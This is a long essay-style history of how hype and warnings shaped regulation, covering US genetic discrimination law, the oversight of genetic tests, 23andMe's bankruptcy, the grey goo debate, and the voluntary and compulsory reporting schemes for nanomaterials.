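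The Act forbids health insurers to use genetic information, including family history and test results, in deciding whom to cover and what to charge. Employers may not use it in hiring, firing, pay or promotion. *Cancer Genetic Predisposition and Clinical Applications* lists several gaps in this protection. The Act does not apply to life, disability or long-term-care insurance, or to employers with fewer than 15 workers, and it protects people only while they have no symptoms. A woman with a mutation that often causes breast cancer can therefore keep her health insurance at the normal price, but a life insurer may turn her down because of the mutation unless her state forbids it.

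Researchers had documented some discrimination, but not much. *Genetic discrimination and life insurance* (Joly, Ngueng Feze and Simard, 2013) reviewed 33 studies published between 1991 and 2012. Fourteen concluded that discrimination existed and was a cause for concern, 16 concluded that it existed but was rare, and three found no evidence of it. Most relied on reports from patients or professionals, and only eight described a formal process for validating the cases. Many concerned Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder that almost everyone with the mutation develops if they live long enough. Insurers have a much stronger financial reason to care about that mutation than about a variant that raises the risk of Crohn's disease to one in 500. The review also concerned life insurance, which the 2008 Act left out, so it provides little evidence of how common the forbidden practices were.

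### Did speculation drive the law?

In 2013, the health lawyer who had helped to criticise the genomic bubble and three other scholars made a similar charge against the warnings. They argued that lawmakers had relied more on speculation and anecdote than on evidence about discrimination and other harms. Some people had predicted that test results would leave patients anxious or fatalistic, but studies found little lasting effect of any kind. Others had predicted that gene patents would keep patients from being tested, and the evidence for that was mixed. The group suggested that ethics researchers might have hyped the dangers for some of the same reasons that scientists hyped the benefits, including the need for grants and press attention. The US genome institute had funded some of the group's own work, which counts against the idea that such grants secure researchers' agreement.

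In their view, both kinds of exaggeration came from overestimating how much genes predict. A genetic test would be a medical breakthrough, or a powerful tool for insurers to use against people, only if genes predicted illness well. *Through the Lens of the Sequence* had already called genetic determinism, the belief that people are entirely the product of their genes, the "central nightmare" of the field, and complained that metaphors such as the "book of life" encouraged it. Juengst wrote that society tended to credit genetic information with an "occult power" to define people and predict their futures. Promoters and critics were both prone to this mistake because both had reason to stress how much the genome would reveal.

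Defenders of the Act reply that Congress did not need to wait for discrimination to become widespread before forbidding it. The Act's preamble cited past abuses, including state laws for compulsory sterilisation, the sickle-cell screening of the 1970s, and a government laboratory in California accused of testing workers' blood without their consent. Congress also wanted to "allay" people's concerns so that they would take part in research and use genetic tests, which gave it a reason to act even if those concerns were unjustified. The four scholars accepted much of this reply. They acknowledged that rights and ethical principles can justify a law, that public debate may have helped to prevent some harms, and that lawmakers saw no good reason to allow discrimination over something people cannot control. They objected to the claim that the harm was already widespread.

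The predicted "genetic underclass" was an inflated expectation, but the law it helped to produce was a reasonable precaution. It barely burdened insurers and employers if they seldom used genetic tests, and it protected many people if they were about to start. The law has been less successful at reassuring people. *Polygenic risk scores in the clinic* reports that fear of discrimination still deters some people from learning their genetic risks, though there is little documentation that such discrimination is widespread. Part of that fear is reasonable, because the law does not cover life insurance. Several US states have passed or considered laws to close this gap, and *Cardiovascular genetic counselor decision making about discussing life insurance with patients* notes that Canada, Britain and Australia restrict life insurers' use of genetic tests.

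### Tests on sale before anyone had checked them

A test can also do harm by giving a wrong result, or by correctly detecting a variant that does not indicate disease. Regulators distinguish analytical validity, which is whether the laboratory correctly detects a variant, from clinical validity, which is whether the variant indicates a disease. Clinical validity matters most when a condition is rare. Suppose a disorder affects one pregnancy in 20,000, and a blood test finds every case but also gives a false positive in one healthy pregnancy in 1,000. Among 20,000 women, the test will give one correct warning and about 20 false ones, so roughly 95 per cent of the warnings will be wrong. In 2022 the FDA warned that some women had ended pregnancies based on prenatal screening results without a further test to confirm them.

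Two national committees, one created by the ELSI programme, had foreseen this problem and proposed standards in 1997 and 2000 that genetic tests should meet before doctors used them. But Congress passed no law to enforce such standards, and companies began selling tests directly to the public.

The best known of these companies, 23andMe, started in 2007. Customers posted a tube of saliva and received reports on their ancestry and health. In 2010 congressional investigators sent samples from the same people to four such companies and got contradictory results. Different companies told one man that his risk of prostate cancer was below average, average and above average. In November 2013 the FDA ordered 23andMe to stop marketing its health reports, which by then covered 254 diseases and conditions, because the company had not shown that they were accurate. The agency worried that a false result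 for a breast cancer gene might lead a healthy woman to have surgery or reassure a woman who was in danger.

The company stopped selling the health reports in the United States and began submitting evidence. In 2015 the FDA authorised its carrier test for Bloom syndrome, a rare inherited disorder, and in 2017 it authorised reports on the risk of ten diseases. A breast cancer report followed in 2018, with a warning that it detected only three of more than 1,000 known mutations in the two relevant genes. The FDA had restricted claims that the company could not support, then allowed them in stages as the company supplied evidence.

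### The rule on laboratory tests

Most genetic tests that doctors order did not go through this process because they are laboratory-developed tests, which a single laboratory designs and performs itself rather than selling as a kit. The FDA gained broad powers over medical devices in 1976 and maintained that these tests were devices, but it generally chose not to enforce the rules against them. At that time most were simple procedures that hospital specialists carried out by hand in small numbers, but by the 2010s companies were running complex genetic tests on samples from all over the country. A test might therefore need FDA authorisation if a customer bought it online but not if a doctor ordered it from a laboratory, even if its scientific weaknesses were the same.

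Papagiannopoulos's *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration* traces the FDA's attempts to regulate these tests. The agency claimed authority over them in a 1992 draft but retreated when laboratories objected. In 2014 it proposed phasing in regulation, and in 2016 a House committee told it to stop and wait for legislation. Congress considered several bills but passed none. In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule that treated the tests as devices, to take effect in stages over four years. The agency estimated that the rule would at first affect 79,114 tests at 1,181 laboratories and cost laboratories more than $1 billion a year, although it planned to spare many existing tests from full review.

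Laboratories sued, and on 31 March 2025 a federal court in Texas struck the rule down. The Congressional Research Service's *District Court Rules FDA Lacks Authority to Regulate Laboratory Developed Tests* (2025) explains that the law defines a device by listing physical things, such as instruments, machines and implants, and that the judge held a laboratory's test to be a professional service. Similarly, a radiologist's reading of an X-ray is not a device, even though the radiologist uses one. The judge also noted that Congress had assigned a different agency, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, to supervise laboratories. The government did not appeal, and in September 2025 the FDA restored the old wording.

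The other agency checks that laboratories have qualified staff and perform their tests competently, but its rules do not address clinical validity. Papagiannopoulos concludes that nobody at the federal level regulates the clinical validity of most laboratory-developed tests. But New York State reviews certain tests before laboratories may use them, and insurers can refuse to pay for tests that lack evidence.

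Hype explains only part of this gap. The judge decided the case on the wording of a statute, and laboratories had opposed regulation for decades because of its cost. They also had a serious argument that regulation could harm patients, since tests for the main breast cancer genes began as laboratory-developed tests and slow approval might have delayed them. Still, Congress passed the 2008 Act almost unanimously to ban a form of discrimination that researchers had rarely documented, yet over three decades it could not agree on how to check the tests' clinical validity. The feared discrimination was easy to understand, had an obvious culprit and cost little to forbid, whereas clinical validity was a technical question and checking it would cost an established industry a great deal.

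In May 2026 Representative Neal Dunn introduced the first bill on the subject since the ruling, according to Covington's *Enhancing Clinical Laboratory Innovation and Access Act (Enhancing CLIA Act) of 2026* (2026). The bill would declare that the tests are not devices and expand the other agency's powers instead. Arnold & Porter's *Oversight of Laboratory Developed Tests One Year After ACLA v. FDA* (2026) describes this as a transfer of authority rather than deregulation, because the bill keeps requirements on validity and on monitoring tests already in use. Arnold & Porter, which advises companies in the industry, expected the FDA to limit itself in the meantime to components, software and serious threats to public health.

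### Fifteen million customers' DNA

On 23 March 2025, eight days before the court's ruling, 23andMe filed for bankruptcy. Investors had valued it at about $6 billion in 2021, partly because they hoped its database would lead to new drugs. But most customers needed only one test, the drugs did not arrive in time, and in 2023 hackers obtained information about nearly seven million people. The company's most valuable remaining asset was the genetic data of some 15 million customers, which could be sold in bankruptcy. About 1.9 million of them asked the company to delete their data.

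More than two dozen states objected that 23andMe could not sell such information without each customer's consent. The drug company Regeneron won the first auction, but a non-profit led by Anne Wojcicki, a founder of 23andMe, then outbid it with $305 million. The judge approved the sale in June 2025. The worst fears did not come true, because the buyer promised to keep the existing privacy policy and to let customers delete their data.

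Customers had to rely largely on that promise and a patchwork of state laws. The federal rules on medical privacy generally do not cover companies that sell tests directly to the public, and the 2008 Act governs how health insurers and employers use genetic information, but not who may own it. The danger to these customers arose when expectations for a genetics company collapsed. In the long debate over genetic privacy, Congress had concentrated on how powerful institutions might use the data, and had made no specific rule for what happens to it when the company holding it runs out of money.

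## Nanotechnology, 1986–2006: from self-replicating machines to toxic particles

In January 2000, President Clinton announced a large research programme called the US National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI). Nanotechnology means making and controlling things smaller than about 100 nanometres, and a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre. A red blood cell is about 7,000 nanometres across, and a ball-shaped virus is 60 to 100. But by 2000 people were using the word for two very different pursuits, one of which was purely theoretical.

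### Two meanings of one word

Eric Drexler, an engineer then affiliated with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, popularized the word "nanotechnology" with his 1986 book, *Engines of Creation*. He imagined "assemblers", molecule-sized machines that would build things by holding reactive molecules in exactly the right place until they bonded, though nobody had built such a machine. Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, lists what Drexler expected of them: goods of any kind made with perfect precision and no pollution, something approaching immortality, and the settlement of the solar system.

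Chemists and materials scientists also used the word "nanotechnology" for very small particles, tubes and coatings. Cutting a material into smaller pieces exposes more of its surface (a cube divided into a thousand equal cubes has ten times the surface). At a few nanometres, other properties can change too. Some insulators conduct electricity, and some opaque powders become transparent, so manufacturers can put titanium dioxide, the white pigment in paint, into clear sunscreen. Swiss Re's *Nanotechnology* (2004) notes that tyre makers were already adding carbon black to rubber in the 1920s, without realising that its ultra-small particles made the tyres last.

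The NNI, which began with a proposed budget of about half a billion dollars a year, mostly paid for the second kind of work, but its promoters often described it in language closer to Drexler's. Toumey (2005), in *Narratives for Nanotech*, finds "childish enthusiasm" in the government's early documents, which mentioned invisible aircraft, smokeless industry and tiny devices that would seek out cancer cells. Clinton asked people to imagine the Library of Congress in a device the size of a sugar cube. However, officials distanced themselves from assemblers, which Toumey thinks protected them from being accused of spending taxes on fantasies.

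Some evidence that the programme owed a debt to Drexler comes from Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who became both a leading advocate of a national programme and Drexler's best-known critic. Smalley wrote that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 was "the trigger event that started my own journey in nanotechnology". The New Atlantis, a magazine sympathetic to Drexler, argued in 2004 that when politicians discussed nanotechnology's potential they were thinking of molecular machines rather than products such as stain-free trousers. This is weaker evidence, because it is hard to check what legislators were thinking.

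Once the United States had committed itself, other countries felt they had to follow, and about 60 started national programmes between 2001 and 2004. Audétat (2022) reports in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention* that the more fantastic stories made many European scientists and officials uneasy. The officials nevertheless saw no option but to fund nanotechnology to stay competitive, which fits the fear of standing aside that van Lente described.

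### How to count to a trillion

In March 2001 the National Science Foundation, the US agency that led the NNI, published a forecast that nanotechnology products would be worth $1 trillion a year by 2015. In 2007 the consultancy Cientifica estimated $2.95 trillion by 2015, and another consultancy, Lux Research, forecast a similar figure for 2014.

In Nanowerk's *Debunking the trillion dollar nanotechnology market size hype*, Michael Berger explained how analysts arrived at such numbers. They added up the full price of every product with a nanoscale ingredient or part. If a $100 dose of a drug contained ten cents' worth of nanomaterial, they counted $100, which is 1,000 times the value of the nanomaterial. If one component of a Chevrolet Impala contained nanoparticles, they counted the price of the whole car. Lux expected nanomaterials to bring in about $3.6 billion in 2010, but put the "nanotechnology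 impact" that year at roughly $1.5 trillion, some 400 times as much. Cientifica included semiconductors because the features on computer chips had shrunk below 100 nanometres.

A later market study counted more narrowly and put worldwide nanotechnology revenue in 2015 at $26 billion, about a fortieth of the famous figure. IEEE Spectrum's *Sales Figures for Nanomaterials Constitute Just One Economic Metric of Nanotechnology* reports this estimate but defends the broader method, on the grounds that if a drug works only because a nanoparticle delivers it, the drug's whole price depends on that ten-cent particle. That is a fair point about the drug, but counting the full price is a poor way to measure an industry. If the makers of a car's tyres, brakes and battery each claimed the full price of the car, their combined markets would be worth several times what anyone paid for cars.

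The broad method also made the forecast likely to come true, since manufacturers were already shrinking components. By that measure, sales had reached about $250 billion in 2009, close to the growth forecast in 2000. The trillion-dollar figure was misleading mainly because readers took it for the size of a new industry. People also repeated it without its assumptions. The original forecast included two million nanotechnology workers, but by 2007 Cientifica was putting the number at 200 million.

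Berger complained that the figure turned up everywhere in articles, business plans and funding applications. But people who worried about safety used such projections too. Swiss Re repeated the forecast of a trillion-dollar market by 2015, and argued that insurers should study the hazards without delay because the products would spread so fast.

### Grey goo

Drexler had described the danger along with the promise. A single assembler could make only a microscopic amount of anything, so to be useful it would first have to build more assemblers. If each took 1,000 seconds to copy itself, one assembler would become about 68 billion after ten hours and 36 doublings. Drexler calculated that, as long as the raw materials held out, the machines would weigh a ton within a day and more than the Earth within two. Without a built-in stopping point, they would turn the planet into a mass of copies, which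 became known as "grey goo".

For more than a decade, few people outside an internet newsgroup and a circle of enthusiasts discussed this. Then in April 2000, three months after Clinton's announcement, Bill Joy published an essay, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", in *Wired* magazine. He argued that researchers should give up some lines of work, including machines that copy themselves. Joy had co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems, which made him hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology. In 2002 Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, about an escaped swarm of tiny machines, became a bestseller. In April 2003 a British newspaper reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo, and the press took up the subject worldwide.

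Scientists reacted with some alarm. Wolfgang Heckl, a nanoscientist, feared that frightened readers of *Prey* would call their senators and that the field would lose its funding. Harry Kroto, who had discovered the carbon molecule called the buckyball with Smalley and others, accused the prince of "a complete disconnection from reality". Arie Rip, van Lente's co-author on membranes, later studied the episode with Marloes van Amerom in *Emerging De Facto Agendas Surrounding Nanotechnology* (2010). They suspect that scientists feared the public much more than the public feared grey goo. Toumey likewise found that Americans had hardly heard of nanotechnology, so there was little public reaction to measure.

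Grey goo was plainly inflated as a near-term danger, since it required a machine that nobody had built and that could sustain itself in the wild. It was harder to dismiss the claim about what such a machine could do if it existed, and the debate moved to whether anyone could ever build an assembler.

### Could an assembler work?

Smalley argued against assemblers in *Scientific American* in 2001. A chemical reaction involves several atoms at once, so a machine would need several "fingers" to control it. These fingers, themselves made of atoms, would be too fat to fit into the tiny space where the reaction happens. They would also be too sticky, because an atom would bond to the finger that picked it up and could not be released where it was wanted.

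Drexler answered with an open letter, and in December 2003 *Chemical & Engineering News* printed the whole correspondence. Drexler objected that he had never proposed the fingers Smalley described. An assembler would position whole molecules, whose atoms are already bonded to one another. The ribosome in living cells is a precedent, since it links amino acids into proteins without fingers.

Smalley accepted that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry, but pointed out that they need water. They cannot make silicon crystals, steel, copper or anything that is unstable in water, so a machine that depended on them could never build a laser or a computer memory. If Drexler meant an enzyme-like chemistry that worked without water, Smalley wrote, chemists had missed it for centuries, and he asked Drexler to describe it.

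In reply, Drexler described a desktop factory with computers, conveyors and mechanical arms, but no living cells or roaming robots. When chemicals react in a liquid, their molecules collide at random. An arm would instead keep apart the molecules that should not meet and repeatedly press the right pair together at the best angle. For well-chosen molecules, according to Drexler, this could work reliably about a million times a second.

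Smalley did not believe that positioning molecules was enough to control how they react. When two molecules meet, many atoms shift at once, and the product depends on the paths they all take. An arm controls only a few of those motions, so it would cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one. Controlling the rest would take a carefully shaped group of surrounding atoms, "something very much like an enzyme", which would again require a liquid. Smalley expected very few reactions to work by position alone.

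Their dispute had narrowed to how many useful reactions a machine can bring about just by holding molecules in place. This was a question for experiment, and neither man had the answer. Smalley's objection about fingers was a poor one against what Drexler had proposed. His objection about chemistry was much better, but it showed that Drexler had not demonstrated a working method, not that none could exist. Rip and van Amerom call the exchange inconclusive to some extent, yet American officials, businesses and many scientists treated it as a victory for Smalley. The aim could still attract money when it was kept apart from Drexler's programme. In 2007 a British research council granted £2.5 million for a machine to build materials molecule by molecule.

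Drexler and Smalley were also concerned about policy. Drexler wanted an independent scientific review and thought a country that failed to develop molecular manufacturing would in effect disarm itself. Smalley believed talk of catastrophe threatened public support for the field, and he accused Drexler of scaring children.

### What Congress ordered

Two days after the exchange appeared, President George W. Bush signed the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), which gave the NNI a permanent basis in law. The House version of the bill had included the review that Drexler wanted, a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible, how long it might take and what research it would need. Brad Sherman, a California congressman who supported Drexler, had written the provision. Nanoscientists protested, and Rip and van Amerom write that an industry group, the NanoBusiness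 Alliance, may also have lobbied against it.

In the final text, the US Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, for a one-time study of "molecular self-assembly". This changed the earlier wording more than it might appear, because in self-assembly molecules jostle in a liquid or gas until they settle into a stable structure, without a machine placing them. Chemists already knew that this worked. The clause also mentioned manufacturing devices "at the molecular scale", which left some room for Drexler's question, but Mark Modzelewski of the NanoBusiness Alliance doubted that anyone would pursue it.

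The National Research Council's *Statement of Task* included a study of Drexler's kind of manufacturing in a wider review of the NNI, published in 2006. The committee found that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing might become, and recommended funding research that could produce experimental demonstrations. This was a sensible response to an unresolved question, but most of the field had declared the matter settled three years earlier.

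The act also required research on the ethical, legal and environmental concerns that nanotechnology raised. Large research centres had to include such work, officials had to arrange public discussions such as citizens' panels, and a new centre was to study nanotechnology's effects on society. A second one-time study, on responsible development, was to consider self-replicating machines, their release into the environment, and the use of nanotechnology to enhance human intelligence or develop artificial intelligence. Unlike the law on the genome programme, the act set aside no fixed share of the budget for social questions. It also gave no agency new power over the nanomaterials already on sale and did not require manufacturers to test them.

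### The agenda moves to particles

Warnings about particles had begun before the argument over grey goo peaked. In March 2002 scientists from a research centre at Rice University told the US Environmental Protection Agency that engineered nanomaterials might accumulate in the body. That July the ETC Group, an organisation based in Canada that campaigns on new technologies, proposed that laboratories and companies stop making nanomaterials until people knew more about their environmental effects. In January 2003 it called for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials.

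At first, promoters denied that there was anything to discuss. In a fairly mild report in July 2003, Greenpeace UK expressed interest in the technology's benefits and warned only that a moratorium might become necessary if industry did not invest more in research on risks. Modzelewski called the report "industrial terrorism". Sherwood Boehlert, who chaired the House science committee, responded that there would always be "people on the extreme".

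Attitudes changed within about a year. At a chemistry conference in March 2004, the toxicologist Eva Oberdörster reported signs of damage in the brains of young bass that had spent two days in water containing buckyballs. Other scientists criticised the method, but newspapers covered the result widely. In May Swiss Re published its study, warning that some nanoparticles can pass from the lungs into the blood, that researchers had found test particles in animals' brains, and that normal water treatment would not remove all nanoparticles. The company said in a press statement that "insufficient research" had been done to tell whether this made them dangerous.

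Rip and van Amerom regard Swiss Re's study, which compared nanotubes to asbestos, as the point when the balance shifted permanently. An insurer has no obvious reason to frighten people away from products it would like to insure, and Swiss Re noted that existing policies generally already covered these products, whatever their effects turned out to be. Yet when Munich Re, another large reinsurer, raised similar concerns in January 2002, hardly anyone responded. The first toxicology results arrived between the two warnings, but attention to the risks had changed more than knowledge of them.

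Promoters and critics of nanotechnology now both had reason to drop grey goo. Promoters could appear responsible by supporting research on particles while dismissing self-replicating machines as science fiction. Critics no longer needed a frightening story to be heard, and telling one might have damaged their new respectability. The ETC Group had listed grey goo among its concerns in 2003, but in July 2004 it denied ever having mentioned it and blamed promoters for spreading the idea. Prince Charles said the same month that he had never believed in it. Even Drexler, in an article with Chris Phoenix, argued that molecular factories would not need machines that could copy themselves independently, and that military misuse was a more urgent worry. Journalists reported the article as a surrender.

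By October 2004, environmental groups, companies such as DuPont and L'Oréal, and the NanoBusiness Alliance all sat on an international council to study the risks of nanoparticles. In 2005, Boehlert called for more money for safety research, "before we cause problems".

Rip and van Amerom conclude that nobody planned this agenda and that it grew out of people's reactions to one another. They relied partly on newsletters, blogs and their own experience of the field, and they admit that some of this material is gossip, though they call it "authoritative". The public reversals are well documented, but the motives behind them are largely inference. They also point out that under the new consensus, after 2006, most people in the field expected nanoparticles to be risky and lost sight of how little evidence there was.

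### What the Royal Society recommended

The British government had commissioned its own inquiry from the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering in June 2003. They published their report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), on 29 July. It covered grey goo only briefly and concentrated on nanoparticles that are free to move, as in a powder or a spray. People seemed unlikely to inhale particles fixed inside a solid, such as a computer chip or a tennis racket.

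Their advice on free particles was strict. Regulators should treat a chemical in nanoparticle form as a new substance, even if they had already assessed the same chemical in larger pieces. Nanoparticle ingredients should pass a full safety assessment before going into consumer products, and labels should list them. Companies should publish their safety data. Factories and laboratories should handle the particles as if they were hazardous, and nobody should release them into the environment to clean up pollution until researchers had shown this was safe.

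They rejected a moratorium because they thought that most of nanotechnology posed no new danger and that the regulation and research they proposed would deal with the part that might. They saw no case for stopping production if the government adopted these measures. A general ban would also have halted work on fixed materials, and a ban that covered laboratories would have made it harder to produce the particles that toxicologists needed to test.

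The ETC Group welcomed most of the advice but suspected that the decision on a moratorium was "based more on politics than science". In its response, *UK Report* (2004), it asked whether requiring a full safety assessment before sale amounted to a "de facto moratorium". The requirement might have had that effect on some new ingredients, at least for a time. But unlike a moratorium, it would have let each product go on sale once its maker supplied evidence that it was safe. The ETC Group made a better point when it asked what should happen to products already in the shops. The two academies' argument against a moratorium would also be much weaker if the government did not follow their advice.

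### Did grey goo distract from the real hazard?

"If and Then", a 2007 article by the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, makes the best-known case that such speculation does harm. Nordmann described a common argument in which a writer begins with a possibility (if machines could copy themselves) and ends with a demand (then we must decide now how to control them). The writer drops the "if" along the way, and readers end up debating the consequences of something that may never happen. Nordmann was thinking mainly of ethicists who discussed enhanced brains and greatly extended lives, but the criticism applies equally well to grey goo. He argued that people can give only limited attention to ethical questions, so attention to incredible futures leaves less for present problems.

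Swiss Re had made much the same complaint in 2004, writing that attention had been "riveted" on robots and self-assembly while the hazards of real materials had attracted little. The 2003 act partly supports this, since Congress asked specifically about self-replicating machines when people were already using sunscreens that contained nanoparticles. In spring 2004, the ETC Group noted in *Nanotech News in Living Colour* that governments had begun to discuss the particles openly, but at least a decade late.

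The speculation probably also helped draw attention to the risks of particles. Munich Re's warning about nanotechnology before the grey goo scare got no reaction, while Swiss Re's warning after it got a worldwide one. Rip and van Amerom believe the fuss over Prince Charles contributed to the British government's decision, two months later, to commission the inquiry that produced the strongest recommendations on particles. They also suggest that the ETC Group and the prince may have used grey goo to draw attention to risks in general. Scientists' fear of a public backlash also gave them a motive to show that they took some risk seriously, and particles were the risk they could study.

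The timing fits the second reading better. Concern about grey goo and concern about particles grew together in 2003. If grey goo had crowded out the real hazard, concern about particles should have been weakest when grey goo was most prominent. Particles had become a respectable subject by mid-2004, so the distraction probably delayed attention to them by a year or two at most. But one episode cannot show what would have happened without the scare, and the toxicologists might have found an audience anyway. Nordmann's criticism applies more clearly to the years before 2003, when the people who thought hardest about nanotechnology's dangers were mostly thinking about machines that did not exist.

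The scare also did harm that neither reading accounts for. To distance themselves from grey goo, scientists and officials shut out Drexler and dismissed the question of whether molecular manufacturing might one day matter for security. They based this on an argument that had settled very little.

Up to 2006, the attention brought mostly reports, conferences and research money. That year, Britain's environment department took the country's first practical step to find out which nanomaterials companies were making, by asking firms to send in their data voluntarily.

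## Nanomaterials, 2006–2026: voluntary reporting, late rules and what outlasted the excitement

The British scheme opened in September 2006, and by late 2008 it had received 11 submissions, nine from industry and two from universities. Officials had to ask who was making nanomaterials because chemicals law did not provide that information, and American officials had the same problem. Legislators had written these laws on the reasonable assumption that a chemical's danger depends on its composition and quantity, but both can be poor guides to the danger of very small particles.

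### How a familiar chemical can become a different hazard

Toxicologists usually measure a dose by weight. This can mislead when particles do not dissolve, because much of the damage may happen where their surface touches a cell, and a gram of fine powder has far more surface than a gram of coarse powder. According to the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *A look back at the NNI's interagency nanoEHS research collaboration*, early studies suggested that size, surface area and surface chemistry might all help to predict toxicity. In 2011 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which studies workplace hazards for the US government, recommended a limit of 0.3 milligrams of ultrafine titanium dioxide per cubic metre of air, compared with 2.4 milligrams for coarser particles of the same chemical.

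A nanomaterial's shape can also affect how harmful it is. In 2008 Craig Poland, Ken Donaldson and colleagues injected carbon nanotubes into the abdomens of mice, where the lining resembles the tissue around the lungs in which asbestos causes cancer. Long nanotubes produced inflammation and scarring like that from long asbestos fibres, while short or tangled ones did not, probably because the cells that clear debris cannot swallow a fibre longer than themselves. Because the team injected the nanotubes, the experiment could not show whether any worker would inhale enough to fall ill.

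Regulators could not conclude from these results that a material was dangerous just because it was small. *Nanotechnology* (2012), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), noted that size alone is not enough to indicate risk, and that a nanotube's length and purity may also matter. Regulators therefore needed to know which materials companies were making, in what form, and who was exposed to them.

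US law did not provide this information. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before making a chemical that is not on a national inventory. In January 2008 the EPA confirmed that substances with the same molecular identity count as one chemical, whatever their physical form. A company that began making nanoscale particles of a listed chemical therefore did not have to submit a new-chemical notice.

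The EPA treated carbon nanotubes as new materials because it considered them distinct from graphite and other listed forms of carbon. Some manufacturers had not understood this, so the agency clarified it in October 2008. It had real power over new materials. Between January 2005 and the end of 2008, it reviewed more than 50 notices for them, and where necessary it limited their uses, required gloves and respirators, or ordered tests.

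Rules based on tonnage left another gap. REACH, the European Union's main chemicals law, came into force in 2007. It requires registration only when a company makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year, and it requires more safety data as the tonnage rises. In the United States, GAO warned that companies might produce nanomaterials in amounts too small to trigger the EPA's reporting rules. Tonnage is a sensible rough guide to exposure for most chemicals, but a poor one for a material that works in such small amounts that manufacturers sell it by the kilogram.

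### The EPA asks for volunteers

The EPA first discussed a voluntary scheme at a public meeting in June 2005 and launched it on 28 January 2008. The basic part asked companies to send, within six months, what they already knew about their nanomaterials. The in-depth part asked them to help pay for new tests. The EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) states that officials seeking participants contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations and spoke at over 30 meetings.

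By the July deadline, 16 companies and associations had responded. By 8 December the total was 29, covering 123 materials, and seven more companies had promised to take part. Four firms had joined the in-depth programme, all of them offering carbon nanotubes or other carbon nanoparticles. The EPA estimated that about 90 per cent of the nanomaterials likely to be on the market had gone unreported. Very few submissions included studies of toxicity or of what happens to the material in the environment, and the agency concluded that "most companies are not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale materials", though it also said in the same report that the scheme "can be considered successful".

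The 90 per cent figure is a rough estimate. The EPA estimated what was on sale from a trade catalogue and an inventory of consumer products, neither compiled for that purpose. The catalogue mixed research samples with commercial goods, and the EPA included foreign suppliers because their products might be imported. Counting chemicals instead of individual materials gives a smaller gap. The EPA identified 91 existing chemicals that companies were probably selling in nanoscale form. Companies made submissions on 28 of them, less than a third, and reported commercial production of only 15.

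The EPA had some grounds for calling the scheme a success. It learned how companies protected their workers and which materials were still in the laboratory. It also found several firms that had failed to submit legally required notices for their nanotubes or buckyballs. But in 2005 its outside advisers had said success would depend on the participation rate and the amount and quality of the information. Participation was low, and the EPA collected very little of the hazard information it most needed.

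Companies had little reason to do more, and the scheme did not change that. A firm that volunteered data spent time and money, and might draw attention to a risk while its competitors stayed silent. American law already required companies to report evidence of a substantial risk, so a firm could avoid having to disclose a bad test result by not running the test.

Some of the EPA's advisers had expected this. Richard Denison, who sat on the advisory committee, was a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group. In the group's *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009), he accused the agency of having "squandered precious time". The committee had recommended more than three years earlier that the EPA start work on compulsory measures at once, alongside the voluntary ones. The EPA instead waited for the voluntary results before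 deciding what to require, so the weak response left the agency without data and delayed the rules.

The EPA closed its voluntary reporting scheme in December 2009. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Needs to Manage Nanomaterial Risks More Effectively* (2011) found that the agency still lacked the information and procedures to manage the risks. The inspectors doubted that compulsory reporting alone would be enough. The EPA's offices had no formal way to share what companies sent in, and the agency depended on industry for its data. One official estimated that up to 90 per cent of notices for new chemicals contained claims of commercial confidentiality, which kept outside scientists from checking the notices.

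### Binding rules, nine to sixteen years after the peak

Public attention to nanotechnology's dangers peaked in 2003 and 2004, with the alarm over grey goo and the reports on particles that followed. In October 2010 the EPA sent the White House budget office a proposal to treat certain new nanoscale materials as significant new uses of a chemical, which would have given the agency 90 days to review each one before production. The EPA was also preparing a rule requiring companies to report on materials already in commerce. Both were still awaiting approval when the inspectors reported at the end of 2011.

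The EPA published a reporting rule in January 2017, which took effect that August, 13 years after the peak. Companies had a year to file a one-time report on what they made, how much, how people might be exposed to it, and any health and safety data they already had. Those planning a new nanoscale form generally had to report 135 days before making it. The rule exempted small companies and required no new tests. It made it mandatory to report much the same information that the voluntary scheme had requested nine years earlier.

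In October 2011 the European Commission recommended a common definition, under which a material counts as a nanomaterial if at least half of its particles measure between 1 and 100 nanometres in one or more dimensions. The threshold is based on the number of particles, not their weight. In a powder with equal numbers of round particles 50 and 500 nanometres wide, the small ones make up half the particles but only about a thousandth of the weight, so the powder qualifies by number but would not by weight. The definition had no legal force until a law adopted it, and the Commission revised it in 2022.

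The EU then amended REACH. Since 1 January 2020, companies registering a substance have had to describe each of its nanoscale forms, including their size, shape and surface treatment, and show that each is safe to use. The Royal Society had given similar advice in 2004, when it recommended assessing a chemical's nanoparticles separately from its larger particles. The one-tonne threshold stayed. Early in 2020, the European Chemicals Agency complained that it had received data on only a small fraction of the substances it expected.

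Some European rules came sooner. A 2009 law on cosmetics required companies to notify the Commission of most nanomaterials in their products and, from July 2013, to mark them "nano" in the list of ingredients. Also in 2013, France set up a compulsory register with a threshold of 100 grams instead of a tonne. It received more than 3,000 declarations in its first year. The register also covered distributors and long-established powders such as carbon black, so its figures are not directly comparable with the 11 British submissions, but the gap is far too large for this wider coverage alone to explain.

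### Titanium dioxide in the lungs and in food

Even a thoroughly studied material such as titanium dioxide was hard to regulate. In an experiment published in 1995, rats that breathed high concentrations of ultrafine titanium dioxide for two years developed lung tumours. Toxicologists have argued ever since about what this means for people. Manufacturers maintain that the rats inhaled so much dust that their lungs could no longer clear it, and that almost any insoluble dust would have had the same effect.

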